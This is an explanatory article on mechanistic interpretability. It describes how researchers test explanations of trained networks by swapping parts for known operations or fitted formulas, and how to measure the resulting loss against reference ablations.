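# Replacing layers of a trained neural network with known operations to test what is understood

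## What it means to replace part of a network with a known operation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by changing them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Even when the trained network works very well, people can rarely tell from its weights what computation it carries out. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each one does, and checking the descriptions.

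Replacing a component with a known operation tests an explanation of what the component does. Someone who thinks that a component blurs an image can replace it with an ordinary blur filter and see whether the network still works. Sharkey and colleagues write that if an explanation is good enough, it should be possible to use it "to build replacement parts for the original network".

A known operation here is a computation that someone wrote down in advance and can explain, such as a filter, a formula or a short program. It may have a few adjustable constants, like the width of a blur. It replaces a part of the network, which can be as small as one neuron or as large as a whole stage of a pipeline. Until the test is over, the operation is only a guess about what that part computes.

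### The network as a chain of functions

Most networks work in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A network with three layers computes

f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x)))

where x is the input, say an image, and f(x) the answer, say "cat". To replace the middle layer is to write a known operation g2 where f2 stood:

f3(g2(f1(x)))

Real networks have dozens of layers, but the notation still works if f1 stands for everything before the part being replaced and f3 for everything after it.

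The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. Held-out data are examples not used in training. Researchers measure performance on them because a network can memorise the examples it trained on. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that starts from a network's existing weights. The performance drop from a replacement is how much worse the network performs on held-out data when g2 replaces f2.

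### Where the idea comes from

One source of the idea is a medical imaging group in Erlangen, Germany, which put known operations into networks before training rather than afterwards. *Frangi-Net* (2017) rebuilt the Frangi filter, a formula that picks out tube-shaped structures such as blood vessels, as an equivalent network. Training then improved on the formula, raising the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as perfect) on photographs of the retina from 0.612 to 0.672. *Precision Learning* (Maier, Schebesch and colleagues, 2017) tried to isolate a metal needle in X-ray images. A plain network produced images with a structural similarity of 54% to the reference, compared with 88% when the data first passed through two transforms known from the physics of X-rays and from earlier work on the problem.

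Neither experiment took a trained network apart, but the 2017 paper's discussion hints at doing so. It suggests interpreting the U-Net, a widely used network for marking out regions in images, as a version of a known signal-processing method, and then trying to approximate the network with traditional tools.

The hint became a programme two years later. Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds*, argued mainly for building known operations in from the start, on the grounds that this lowers a worst-case bound on the error and leaves fewer weights to train. (The name "known operator learning" has stuck to this approach. As *Data-driven Modeling in Metrology* (2024) points out, it has little to do with "operator learning" in the mathematician's sense.) Near the end of the paper come three suggestions for understanding networks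 that already exist or that nobody yet knows how to design:

1. Replace layers with known operations, and watch what happens to performance.
2. Offer the network several known operations side by side, let training weight them, and remove the connections whose weights stay low.
3. Treat any sequence of known operations as a hypothesis about a suitable algorithm for the task, which training can then confirm or refute.

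Only the first of these proposals was backed by a replacement experiment. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach Towards Understanding Deep Networks*, Fu, Breininger and colleagues (2019) exchanged stages of a system that finds blood vessels in the retina and trained each version from end to end. The second proposal had only a diagram. For the third, the 2019 paper reported related work, in which a network was built on the guess that a computationally demanding step in converting magnetic resonance data to the geometry of X-ray images was close to a convolution. The network trained well, which supported a hypothesis about the task, but the work did not examine an already trained network.

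Maier and colleagues also expected that using a known operation would reduce performance little or not at all. Their theory supports this only if the operation is part of the function the network should compute. The bound assumes a target function of the form g(u(x)) with g or u known, so it doesn't apply if the chosen operation is wrong. They conceded that they could not predict the benefit of a known operation before running the experiment.

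*Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging* (Maier, Köstler and colleagues, 2021) compares a trained network to compiled code, the machine instructions that a computer runs easily but a person reads with great difficulty. Programmers can use disassembly to recover the individual instructions, and code lifting to turn them into something closer to the original program. The review proposes a similar process for networks, called "operator mining". The comparison is only partly helpful, because a trained network has no human-written source to recover, as compiled code usually does. But the review cites evidence that networks often develop a modular structure, which makes it reasonable to search for operators in them.

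Interpretability researchers arrived at replacement separately. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at particular orientations. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons from simpler detectors for lines and edges, then built a small artificial version by hand. The hand-made neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of curve radii and orientations. Cammarata and colleagues derived their operations from the network itself, whereas the Erlangen group took theirs from textbooks.

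### Frozen swaps and retrained swaps

In a frozen swap, all weights outside the replaced part stay fixed, while in a retrained swap, some or all of them are trained further with the new operation in place. The two procedures look alike but test different claims, and most of the confusion about what a replacement proves comes from treating them as the same.

An example with small numbers helps. Suppose that f2 takes a row of brightness values and returns another row of the same length, and that someone suspects it of being a blur. The candidate g2 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, so a single bright spot

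0, 0, 4, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 2, 1, 0.

If f2 gives the same row, and does so for other inputs too, the frozen swap costs nothing.

Now suppose f2 returns 0, 3, 6, 3, 0, which is the same blur multiplied by three. The later layers were trained on numbers of that size, so the frozen swap could seriously harm the network's performance even though the guess was nearly right. Setting one adjustable constant in g2 to three fixes this. The swap still counts as frozen because no other weight has changed.

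Suppose instead that f2 returns 0, −4, 8, −4, 0. This layer sharpens, which is roughly the opposite of blurring, so the frozen swap ought to fail. But if we retrain the other layers around the blur, the network may recover completely. Perhaps f1 learns to sharpen the image before the blur reaches it, or f3 learns to recognise cats in blurry pictures. Either way, the retrained network does the task with a blur in the middle even though the original f2 did not blur.

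A retrained swap tests whether a network can do the task with this operation in it, which may be all that matters to an engineer who wants a smaller or more transparent system. Anyone who claims to understand an existing network needs a frozen swap, which tests whether the operation can stand in for what that particular network does.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, state the frozen swap as a formal condition, which they call component replaceability. Their known operation, h, works on concepts that a person can name, while the network passes around long lists of numbers. They therefore add two translators: α turns the network's numbers into those concepts, and γ turns the concepts back into numbers. For the middle layer of the three-layer network, the condition reads

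Pr[ f(x) = f3(γ(h(α(f1(x))))) ] ≥ 1 − ε

In words, the altered network gives a different answer from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn at random from a chosen source. The comparison is with the original network's output, so the test inputs don't need correct answers attached, and a swap that fixes one of the network's mistakes counts against the operation. This is stricter than checking whether accuracy held up, since a swap can change many individual answers without changing average accuracy.

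The two swaps also allow different kinds of operation. Training computes slopes backwards, from the output towards the input, so if f1 is to train while g2 sits above it, g2 must have a slope with respect to its own input. Maier and colleagues require only a gradient or a sub-gradient. A sub-gradient covers functions with a kink, such as "keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero", which has no single slope at zero, so any value between 0 and 1 will serve there. The *Precision Learning* paper allows even sorting operations. Rounding is a harder case because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so f1 would receive no useful signal. If only f3 trains, g2 needs no slope, since f3 comes after it. A frozen swap sends no training signal through g2, so g2 can be a lookup table or a set of if-statements, provided that its output has the right shape.

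Deletion experiments show that the two tests can give very different results, because a network can depend heavily on weights that it could learn to do without. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, disturbed the largest tenth of the individual weights in image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 45–80% under some disturbances, compared with 3–7% when they disturbed randomly chosen weights. They then deleted weights and retrained the rest. Deleting the whole top tenth did lasting harm, but when they deleted it in narrower bands, the network recovered almost fully from the loss of most bands. The permanent damage came from a thin band around the top 0.1%.

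Whole layers can be dispensable too. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed up to roughly half of the layers of the language model Llama-2-70B before performance collapsed, using a small amount of fine-tuning to repair the damage. If someone had replaced those layers with a filter or formula and then fine-tuned the model, its good performance might have been mistaken for evidence that the replacement worked. To guard against this, researchers can retrain a second copy with the part deleted and nothing in its place, and credit the operation only with the difference in performance between the two copies.

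### What the outcome of a swap can mean

Experimenters hope that a frozen swap will leave performance unchanged, but this can happen simply because the replaced part did not matter. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, one at a time and recorded the change in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better). Removing one layer lowered perplexity by 0.6%, while removing another raised it by 63,419%. Almost any operation that changes its input only slightly would pass as a replacement for the first of these layers, but one that held perplexity steady in place of the second would deserve to be taken seriously.

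Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then reset one layer at a time to the random values it had held before training. This made little difference for every layer except the first, whereas replacing any layer's values with fresh random ones from the same distribution reduced the network to guessing. The original random values worked well as a replacement even though they describe nothing, presumably because the other layers had trained around them. A frozen swap should therefore be compared with a reference replacement, an uninformative substitute such as zero or the part's average output, to show how much performance the network could have lost.

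The reference can also mislead. Language models show what *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, so a part may contribute to the output and still seem unnecessary when removed. The choice of test matters too. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), one method chose layers for deletion by their effect on Wikipedia text and removed a quarter of a Llama model. The model then scored 54.4% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where random guessing scores 50%. Methods that removed deeper layers left it at about 70%. Removing a part can do almost no harm on one kind of data and severe harm on another, and the same must be true of a replacement that gets the part slightly wrong.

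A partial loss of performance is harder to interpret. The candidate may be slightly wrong on every input, or exactly right on most and very wrong on the rest, and the average loss can be the same. For example, if a layer blurs smooth areas but preserves fine texture, a plain blur would match it on the smooth areas and fail on the texture. Examining individual failures is therefore more informative than the average.

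Total loss of performance usually means the guessed operation was wrong. But the guess may be right and only in the wrong units, like the blur that was missing its factor of three, or the substitute's output may be so unlike what the later layers normally receive that they break down for that reason alone. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model, with short programs. When they deliberately used programs of the wrong kind, perplexity rose by more than 1000% by the time the first 5–10% of heads had been replaced. Setting the same heads to zero did far less harm. Since a wrong operation can do much more damage than none, the size of the damage is a poor guide to how important the part was.

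*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised the same difficulty about removing features from a network's input. It argued that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the substituted value was unusual. The solution was to train new models on the altered data, so that the substituted values were no longer unusual to them. This is less useful for understanding an existing network, because the retrained model is a different one.

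Failure after retraining is more informative than failure before it. If the network still cannot do the task after the other layers have been retrained, the operation has probably discarded information that the task requires and that later layers cannot recover. A blur wide enough to make a 3 look like an 8 would do this, unless f1 learned to encode the difference in a form that the blur preserves. Poor training can produce the same failure, so the conclusion depends on how thoroughly the other layers were retrained.

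## Choosing the part and writing the candidate operation

A swap requires choosing which part of the network to remove and which operation to put in its place. The choice of part deserves as much care as the choice of operation, because a poorly chosen part can make a correct idea about the network look wrong.

### What makes a part replaceable

The part needs a clear boundary, so that the experimenter can list everything that enters and everything that leaves. The lists should also be short. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present software that searches for formulas to stand in for parts of a network, and they warn that the number of possible formulas explodes as the number of inputs grows. Their software also fits a separate formula to each output, so a layer with a thousand outputs would need a thousand formulas. (When they replaced layers of a language model, they first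 squeezed each layer's inputs down to 32 numbers and its outputs to 8.)

The part should also do one job, and do all of it. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two parts. The first returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second returns −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Someone guesses that the network computes absolute values, and replaces the first part with that operation. For x = 3 the network still gets 3 + 0 = 3, but for x = −3 it gets 3 + 3 = 6. The swap fails on every negative input, even though the guess was right.

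Tan and colleagues warn that a network may well split a function into fragments like this unless its design prevents it. One remedy is to give each part a separate job before training. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (2026) does so for machines such as industrial robots. The equation of motion comes from physics, and separate learned functions represent the inertia, the potential energy and the forces, such as friction, that drain energy away. The paper suggests that formulas could later replace these functions, but it does not make the replacement. Few of the networks people want to understand have such a design.

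### Where the operation comes from

The Erlangen group took its filters and transforms from domain theory, the established knowledge about a task. Researchers write such operations without looking at the network, so if one fits, the fit can't be the result of tuning. But the network may do the task in a way that the theory doesn't cover.

Reading the weights avoids this problem because it starts from what the network computes. Cammarata and colleagues did this by hand for their curve detectors, which took a lot of expert work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) automated it for small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. RASP is a family of programming languages whose instructions correspond to what a transformer does, such as "gather information from these positions"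 or "apply this function at every position".

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a program with the same outputs. The translation is exact only if fixed linear operations can replace the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its numbers. The program is useless to a reader because its length grows exponentially with the network's size. They then prune whatever has little effect on the answer and try to replace the remaining learned pieces with simple operations from a library, such as "find the positions that hold the same symbol as this one". They accept the result if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, counting an input as a miss if even one symbol is wrong.

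The method often produced short programs for tasks like copying a sequence or counting brackets, but only from networks that also handled inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues take its failure on the other networks as a sign that those networks work in a more tangled way.

Symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that reproduces recorded inputs and outputs, requires less from the experimenter, who supplies the recordings and a list of permitted operators. It can find a formula that nobody had thought of, but that formula may fit the recordings by accident.

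A language model can propose a program instead, which is how Hayes and colleagues obtained candidates for attention heads. Programs can contain conditions, loops and facts about grammar that are hard to put into a formula. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) give a rough idea of how this source differs from reading a network. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward, on 62 simple tasks. Their method, MIPS, turned the trained networks into correct Python code for 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, wrote correct code for 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11.

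Current language models would do far better than GPT-4 Turbo did. But they still draw on code that people have written, so they may well propose the textbook algorithm when the network uses a strange one.

### From recordings to a formula

SymTorch handles every step of replacing a trained part of a network with a formula. It works on networks written in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

1. The user picks a part, and SymTorch puts a wrapper around it that leaves the computation unchanged.
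2. The user runs sample data through the network while the wrapper records what enters and leaves the part.
3. A search program called PySR evolves formulas to fit the recordings. It keeps several populations of formulas and repeatedly draws a few from one of them, usually copying the fittest. It then changes the copy, say by turning a plus into a times, or by exchanging pieces with another good formula. From time to time it simplifies formulas, tunes their constants and moves some of them between populations.
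4. PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity, which is roughly the number of symbols in the formula. This list is the accuracy-complexity front. The user picks a formula from it or lets a score decide.
5. SymTorch removes the part and runs the formula instead. The other weights can stay frozen or go on training, since gradients pass through the formula, and one command brings the original part back.

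The formula describes the part only for inputs like those the sample data produced. If no single formula fits a complicated part, SymTorch can fit one that holds near a chosen input, but this local formula cannot replace the part for all inputs.

The score in step 4 compares each formula with the next simpler one on the front:

score = −log(loss / loss of the simpler formula) ÷ (complexity − complexity of the simpler formula)

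Loss here means the error in reproducing the part's output, and has nothing to do with the loss of the whole network. Suppose that the front for some part holds three formulas:

| Formula | Complexity | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.00 | – |
| x·x + 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| x·x + 1 + 0.1·x | 9 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The middle formula has four more symbols than the first and a loss 20 times smaller. Its score is the natural log of 20, about 3, divided by four, which gives 0.75. The last formula adds another four symbols, but its loss is only 1.25 times smaller, so it scores 0.06. SymTorch chooses the middle formula, although the last is more accurate.

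This rule is sensible for a physicist looking for a law, but riskier for a replacement test, because the score doesn't measure how later layers use the output, and those layers may be sensitive to the small term that the rule drops.

The score can also err in the other direction. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to the answers that a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave to arithmetic questions. For addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, the correct formula was on the front, but a longer one scored better. The best-scoring formula for multiplication included the sine of one of the factors. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as a record of the model's systematic errors. That may describe the answers correctly, but it would be rash to conclude that the model computes a sine.

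### Recovering force laws from a graph network

The method goes back to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which proposed training a network with separable parts, fitting a formula to each part, and then replacing the parts with the formulas. Its main example was the graph network, which suits systems of interacting particles.

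A graph network has an edge function that takes the properties of two particles and returns a short list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach each particle. A node function takes this sum and the particle's own properties and returns the particle's acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, since a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces from its neighbours divided by its mass.

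The resemblance alone does not make the messages forces, but Cranmer and colleagues give an argument that they must be closely related. Ignore mass, write N for the node function, and suppose that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With one neighbour, whose message is e1 and whose force is f1,

N(e1) = f1.

With two neighbours the forces add, so

N(e1 + e2) = f1 + f2 = N(e1) + N(e2).

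N is therefore linear. If a message has as many numbers as a force has components, N also has an inverse, and each message is a linear transformation of the true force. This transformation may stretch or rotate the force or mix its components.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four particles moving in a plane. The particles interacted through an electric charge, a spring, or a force that fell off as 1/r or 1/r², where r is the distance between two particles. For each system, they generated a million snapshots and used 70% of them to train graph networks to predict accelerations from position, velocity, charge and mass.

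They trained five versions that differed in their messages. The standard version had 100 numbers per message, and the bottleneck version had two, to match the two dimensions of the plane. Two versions kept 100 numbers but added a penalty, either L1 or KL, that pushed most of them towards carrying no information. The L1 penalty acts on the size of the numbers, and the KL penalty acts on how far they depart from a standard bell curve. The last version pruned the least variable numbers during training until two were left.

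PySR then fitted formulas to the two most important numbers in the message, using 5,000 recorded examples, in about ten minutes on a single Apple chip. Tan and colleagues gave PySR position differences and the distance r instead of raw coordinates, which is a substantial hint about what a force law should look like. The table shows how many of the two formulas had the right form.

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
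|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The marking was fairly generous. Some of the successes contain a small stray constant, and others include only the horizontal or only the vertical distance. The best ones are impressive, though. For the spring, one message in the bottleneck network came out as

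(1/r − 0.9995)(1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances. A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls in proportion to (1 − 1/r)Δx along one axis and (1 − 1/r)Δy along the other. The formula has this shape, with the two directions mixed and a natural length that is almost exactly right.

Good predictions did not guarantee that the search could recover a formula for every part. On the 1/r² system, the standard and pruned networks predicted about equally well, with average errors of 24.07 and 23.77, but the search recovered one of the two formulas from the standard network and both from the pruned one.

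The edge function also computed something slightly different from what its designers intended. For the 1/r and 1/r² systems, the force depends on both masses, but the formulas left out the mass of the particle that receives the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can just as well learn accelerations, in which case the receiver's mass cancels and the node function only has to pass on the sum. Replacing the edge function with the textbook force law would therefore have produced wrong answers, even though the network had learned the physics correctly.

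Tan and colleagues judged these formulas by comparing them with the known laws. Their experiment shows that the search can recover an operation. It does not test a frozen swap, because they do not report how well the graph networks predict with the formulas switched in.

### Why fitting the parts separately is easier

A search on the raw data would have to find the edge formula and the node formula together, because the data contain no messages. With N candidates for each, that means testing N² combinations. The trained network supplies the messages, so the search can test the N edge candidates and then the N node candidates, for 2N tests in all. In Cranmer and colleagues' illustration, which uses a billion candidates for each formula, this reduces 10^18 tests to two billion.

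They also tried the search without a network, on six particles under a 1/r² force. The search returned a formula that made no physical sense and fitted the data badly.

The saving depends on whether the network divided the problem as the experimenter assumes. Cranmer and colleagues tested four force laws, each in two and three dimensions, and recovered the law in all eight cases from bottleneck networks and in none from standard ones.

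They then applied the method where nobody knew the answer, to predict how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. In a further test they hid the densest fifth of the clumps during training. On those clumps the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's only 0.089. (SymTorch's formulas for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, also beat their network on new trajectories.)

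A formula that does much better than the network on some inputs is very useful for science, but it is harder to use as evidence about the network, because it must be computing something different on those inputs. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the original data, which improves its predictions but makes it a less direct description of the network.

### A transformer built for reading out

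Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built the Discrete Transformer, in which every part is simple enough to replace. Each part appends its result as a new variable, whereas the layers of an ordinary transformer add their results to a shared list of numbers, where many quantities overlap. Attention heads only copy a value from one position in the sequence to another. Small blocks of neurons called sub-MLPs do the arithmetic, and each normally takes two variables and returns one. A final layer adds up the variables with fixed weights. Training narrows each part's input from a blend of variables to specific ones.

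To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues check whether each attention head copies from a fixed number of steps back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. They use PySR to find a formula for each sub-MLP, then work backwards from the output, writing each variable in terms of earlier ones until only the input is left. The few heads that matched neither pattern had no effect on the answer.

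They tested this on 29 tasks, most from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rules PySR's usual operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so the results apply to problems that suit the method. The extracted program was always right on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The other five tasks involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. The programs' typical error on these was below 0.01.

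The four failures were simulating motion in a magnetic field (2% accuracy), dividing binary numbers by three (67%), checking whether brackets balance (98%) and adding binary numbers (99%). MIPS solved binary addition perfectly. For the magnetic field, the program's mean squared error was about 112, the same as the network's training loss, and for division both were 0.22. It seems that the networks never learned these tasks properly and the programs reproduced their mistakes, so the extraction was probably not to blame.

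Zhang and colleagues also varied the architecture on three tasks, training each version three times. The table shows how many runs succeeded for five of the smallest versions, which have one layer.

| Heads | Sub-MLPs | Sum of last two numbers | Motion on a spring | Whether last two bits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 |
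| 2 | 0 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

These results make sense because the network cannot use earlier numbers without a head, and comparing two bits requires arithmetic that the final layer cannot do alone. Every listed version with at least two heads and one sub-MLP succeeded in all three runs on all three tasks, but the programs tended to get longer as the networks grew. Adding two numbers took 22 lines in the smallest networks and 123 in the largest, mostly because several parts did the same thing. Penalizing the final layer's weights removed much of this repetition.

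The number of inputs to each sub-MLP also mattered. On addition modulo 3, the error was 0.065 with one input, 0.0003 with two and 0.003 with four. On a task that combines three bits, sub-MLPs with two inputs failed and those with three worked best. So a part should have few inputs, but enough to do its job.

One more experiment bears on the use of domain theory. The spring network usually learned to compute each position y from the previous two and the current input x:

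y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

When Zhang and colleagues hid the previous two positions, the network learned a different rule that gives the same results:

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

A physicist who knew the task perfectly could not have told which rule a given network used.

### Fitting the operation to its surroundings

The blur that was missing its factor of three only needed rescaling. In a real network, the numbers may also have an offset or mix several quantities.

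Michaud and colleagues found that when their recurrent networks needed to store whole numbers, they usually stored them along slanted directions with an offset added. In one dimension, for example, the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 could appear as the arbitrary-looking values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, which are the originals multiplied by 1.5, plus 0.2. Training doesn't favor the original whole numbers, because the next layer can undo any such transformation without extra computation.

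Code extracted from a network carries over needless complexity from the network's weights. For a network that adds the last five numbers, the first program MIPS produced started its variables at values like 198 and 483 and updated them with lines such as "next a = −b + c + 190". After MIPS converted the weights to a standard form, it produced an equivalent program that stored the last five numbers and added them up.

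The usual solution is to add free constants or an adapter, a learned translation between the operation's numbers and the network's. Some such freedom is unavoidable, but each constant makes it easier for a wrong operation to pass. The program from the Discrete Transformer that checks whether two bits differ gives a good illustration. Call the bits a and b. The sub-MLP computes

m = 3.57(a − 0.41)(b − 0.41) − 0.61

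and the final layer returns

answer = −0.56m + 0.17a + 0.17b.

Multiplying this out gives very nearly a + b − 2ab, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose someone guesses that the sub-MLP computes this function by itself, and replaces it with an operation that returns 1 for different bits and 0 for equal ones. With a = 1 and b = 0, the answer is −0.56 + 0.17 = −0.39, which rounds to 0 instead of 1, so the swap correctly fails.

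But if the guess is allowed one free constant, multiplying its output by −1.48 makes the answer 1.00 when the bits differ, 0 when both are 0, and 0.34 when both are 1. These answers are all correct after rounding, so the wrong guess passes. Yet the replacement outputs 0 for both two zeros and two ones, while the sub-MLP outputs −0.01 and 0.63. Comparing the outputs directly would have exposed the mistake.

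The test therefore depends on what the constants are fitted to. Huang and colleagues fit a matrix that maps each library operation's output to the original part's output, and only then check the network's answers. A matrix fitted to the final answers instead can learn to compensate for an operation that doesn't match the part.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Model Stitching* when they used a trained adapter to join the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another. The combined network could be very accurate even when the two halves came from quite different depths. They suspect that the adapter produced a representation that differed from the one the later layers normally receive but happened to give similar results.

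A powerful enough adapter makes the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a related test, in which researchers copy an internal value from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if the translation between them can be any reversible function. In an experiment on identifying who receives something in a sentence, they got a perfect match from language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

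Restricting the adapter to linear functions blocks this proof, but a linear adapter misses anything the network stores non-linearly. A practical safeguard is to fit the same adapter, just as carefully, to an operation known to be wrong or to an untrained network. If that passes too, the original success is only weak evidence about the operation.

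## Swapping one part while the rest stays fixed, and measuring the loss

After choosing a part and writing a candidate operation to replace it, the experimenter performs the frozen swap by running the same network several times on the same held-out data, changing only what fills the part's place. Most recent work uses language models, whose loss is low when they give a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

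1. Run the original network and record its loss, L_orig.
2. Put a reference replacement, such as zero, in place of the part and record the loss, L_ref.
3. Put the candidate operation there instead and record the loss, L_swap.
4. Repeat step 3 with a deliberately wrong operation of similar size, meaning that it has about as many adjustable constants, fitted just as carefully, and produces outputs of about the same magnitude.

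*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the first three steps on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that were not used to build the replacement. The replacement is a sparse autoencoder, a small learned network that rebuilds a layer's output as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Training determines the list, so the autoencoder isn't a known operation, but people who build autoencoders face the same measurement problem and have done much of the work on it.

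The fourth step guards against replacements that work for reasons unrelated to the idea behind them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed one half of an autoencoder at random values and trained only the other half. The language model's loss was only modestly worse with these autoencoders in place than with fully trained ones. When the random directions could move slightly during training, the difference more or less disappeared. A low loss was therefore poor evidence that the learned directions meant anything. (The mismatched programs of Hayes and colleagues served as this kind of control for attention heads.)

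### Recovered loss

A rise in loss of 0.06 could be trivial or terrible, depending on how much the part contributed in the first place. Recovered loss puts the rise on a scale:

R = (L_ref − L_swap) / (L_ref − L_orig)

The denominator is the damage that the reference replacement does, and the numerator is how much of that damage the candidate avoids. R is 1 if the candidate leaves the loss unchanged, 0 if it does as much damage as the reference, and negative if it does more. R is above 1 if the candidate improves on the original network.

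Suppose that L_orig is 3.20 and L_swap is 3.26. If replacing the part's output with zero gives a loss of 3.50, then

R = (3.50 − 3.26) / (3.50 − 3.20) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

If the reference is the part's mean output instead, and gives a loss of 3.35, then

R = (3.35 − 3.26) / (3.35 − 3.20) = 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.60.

The same swap scores 0.80 or 0.60, so a recovered loss is meaningless unless the reference comes with it.

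By convention, work on autoencoders uses zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the score that way, as does *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders. This can make even a poor replacement score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) put an autoencoder with 16 million units into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the altered model's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% as much computation as GPT-4.

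The autoencoder had replaced the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Setting the stream to zero removes nearly everything the model has computed, so the loss becomes very large. If zeroing had raised the loss from 3.20 to 10 in the example above, the swap with a loss of 3.26 would have scored 0.99.

The opposite problem arises when the part hardly matters. If the reference gives a loss of 3.21, the denominator is 0.01, and random variation can give R almost any value. Publishing the three losses along with R is much safer.

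### What each reference replacement assumes

Zero is a sensible reference only if the part outputs zero when it has nothing to contribute. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a good way to see how badly this can fail. (Ablation is the usual word for knocking out a part.) They gave language models pairs of statements that differed in one detail, so that one was true and the other false. For any value v inserted into a neuron, they calculated a dose:

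λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's outputs on the two statements, and Δ is its output on the partner statement minus its normal output. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its outputs on the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the output it would have had on the partner statement.

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Then m is 2 and Δ is −2, so replacing the 3 with zero gives a dose of −2. This makes the true statement look even more false than its partner, rather than removing the neuron's information about truth. If the two outputs had been 2.1 and 1.9, the dose would have been −20.

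The mean is often closer to neutral. In this example, the mean of the two outputs is 2, which gives a dose of 0. But the mean can be a value that the part never produces. For example, a part that outputs either −10 or 10 may have a mean of 0, which later layers have never received from it.

A resampled replacement is the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. It is always a value the part can produce, but it may contradict everything else in the network. For example, one part might supply information about a football match while the rest of the network processes a sentence about Paris. Some researchers therefore choose the other input by hand, such as the same sentence with different names. This avoids most of the contradictions, but it takes ingenuity for each new task, and the replacement still carries some information about the original sentence.

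Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information the network needed, and spoofing inserts information that misleads it. Only the damage from deletion shows how much the part mattered. To minimize spoofing, they replace the part's output with the constant a* that does the least harm, which they find by starting from the mean and adjusting it with gradient descent.

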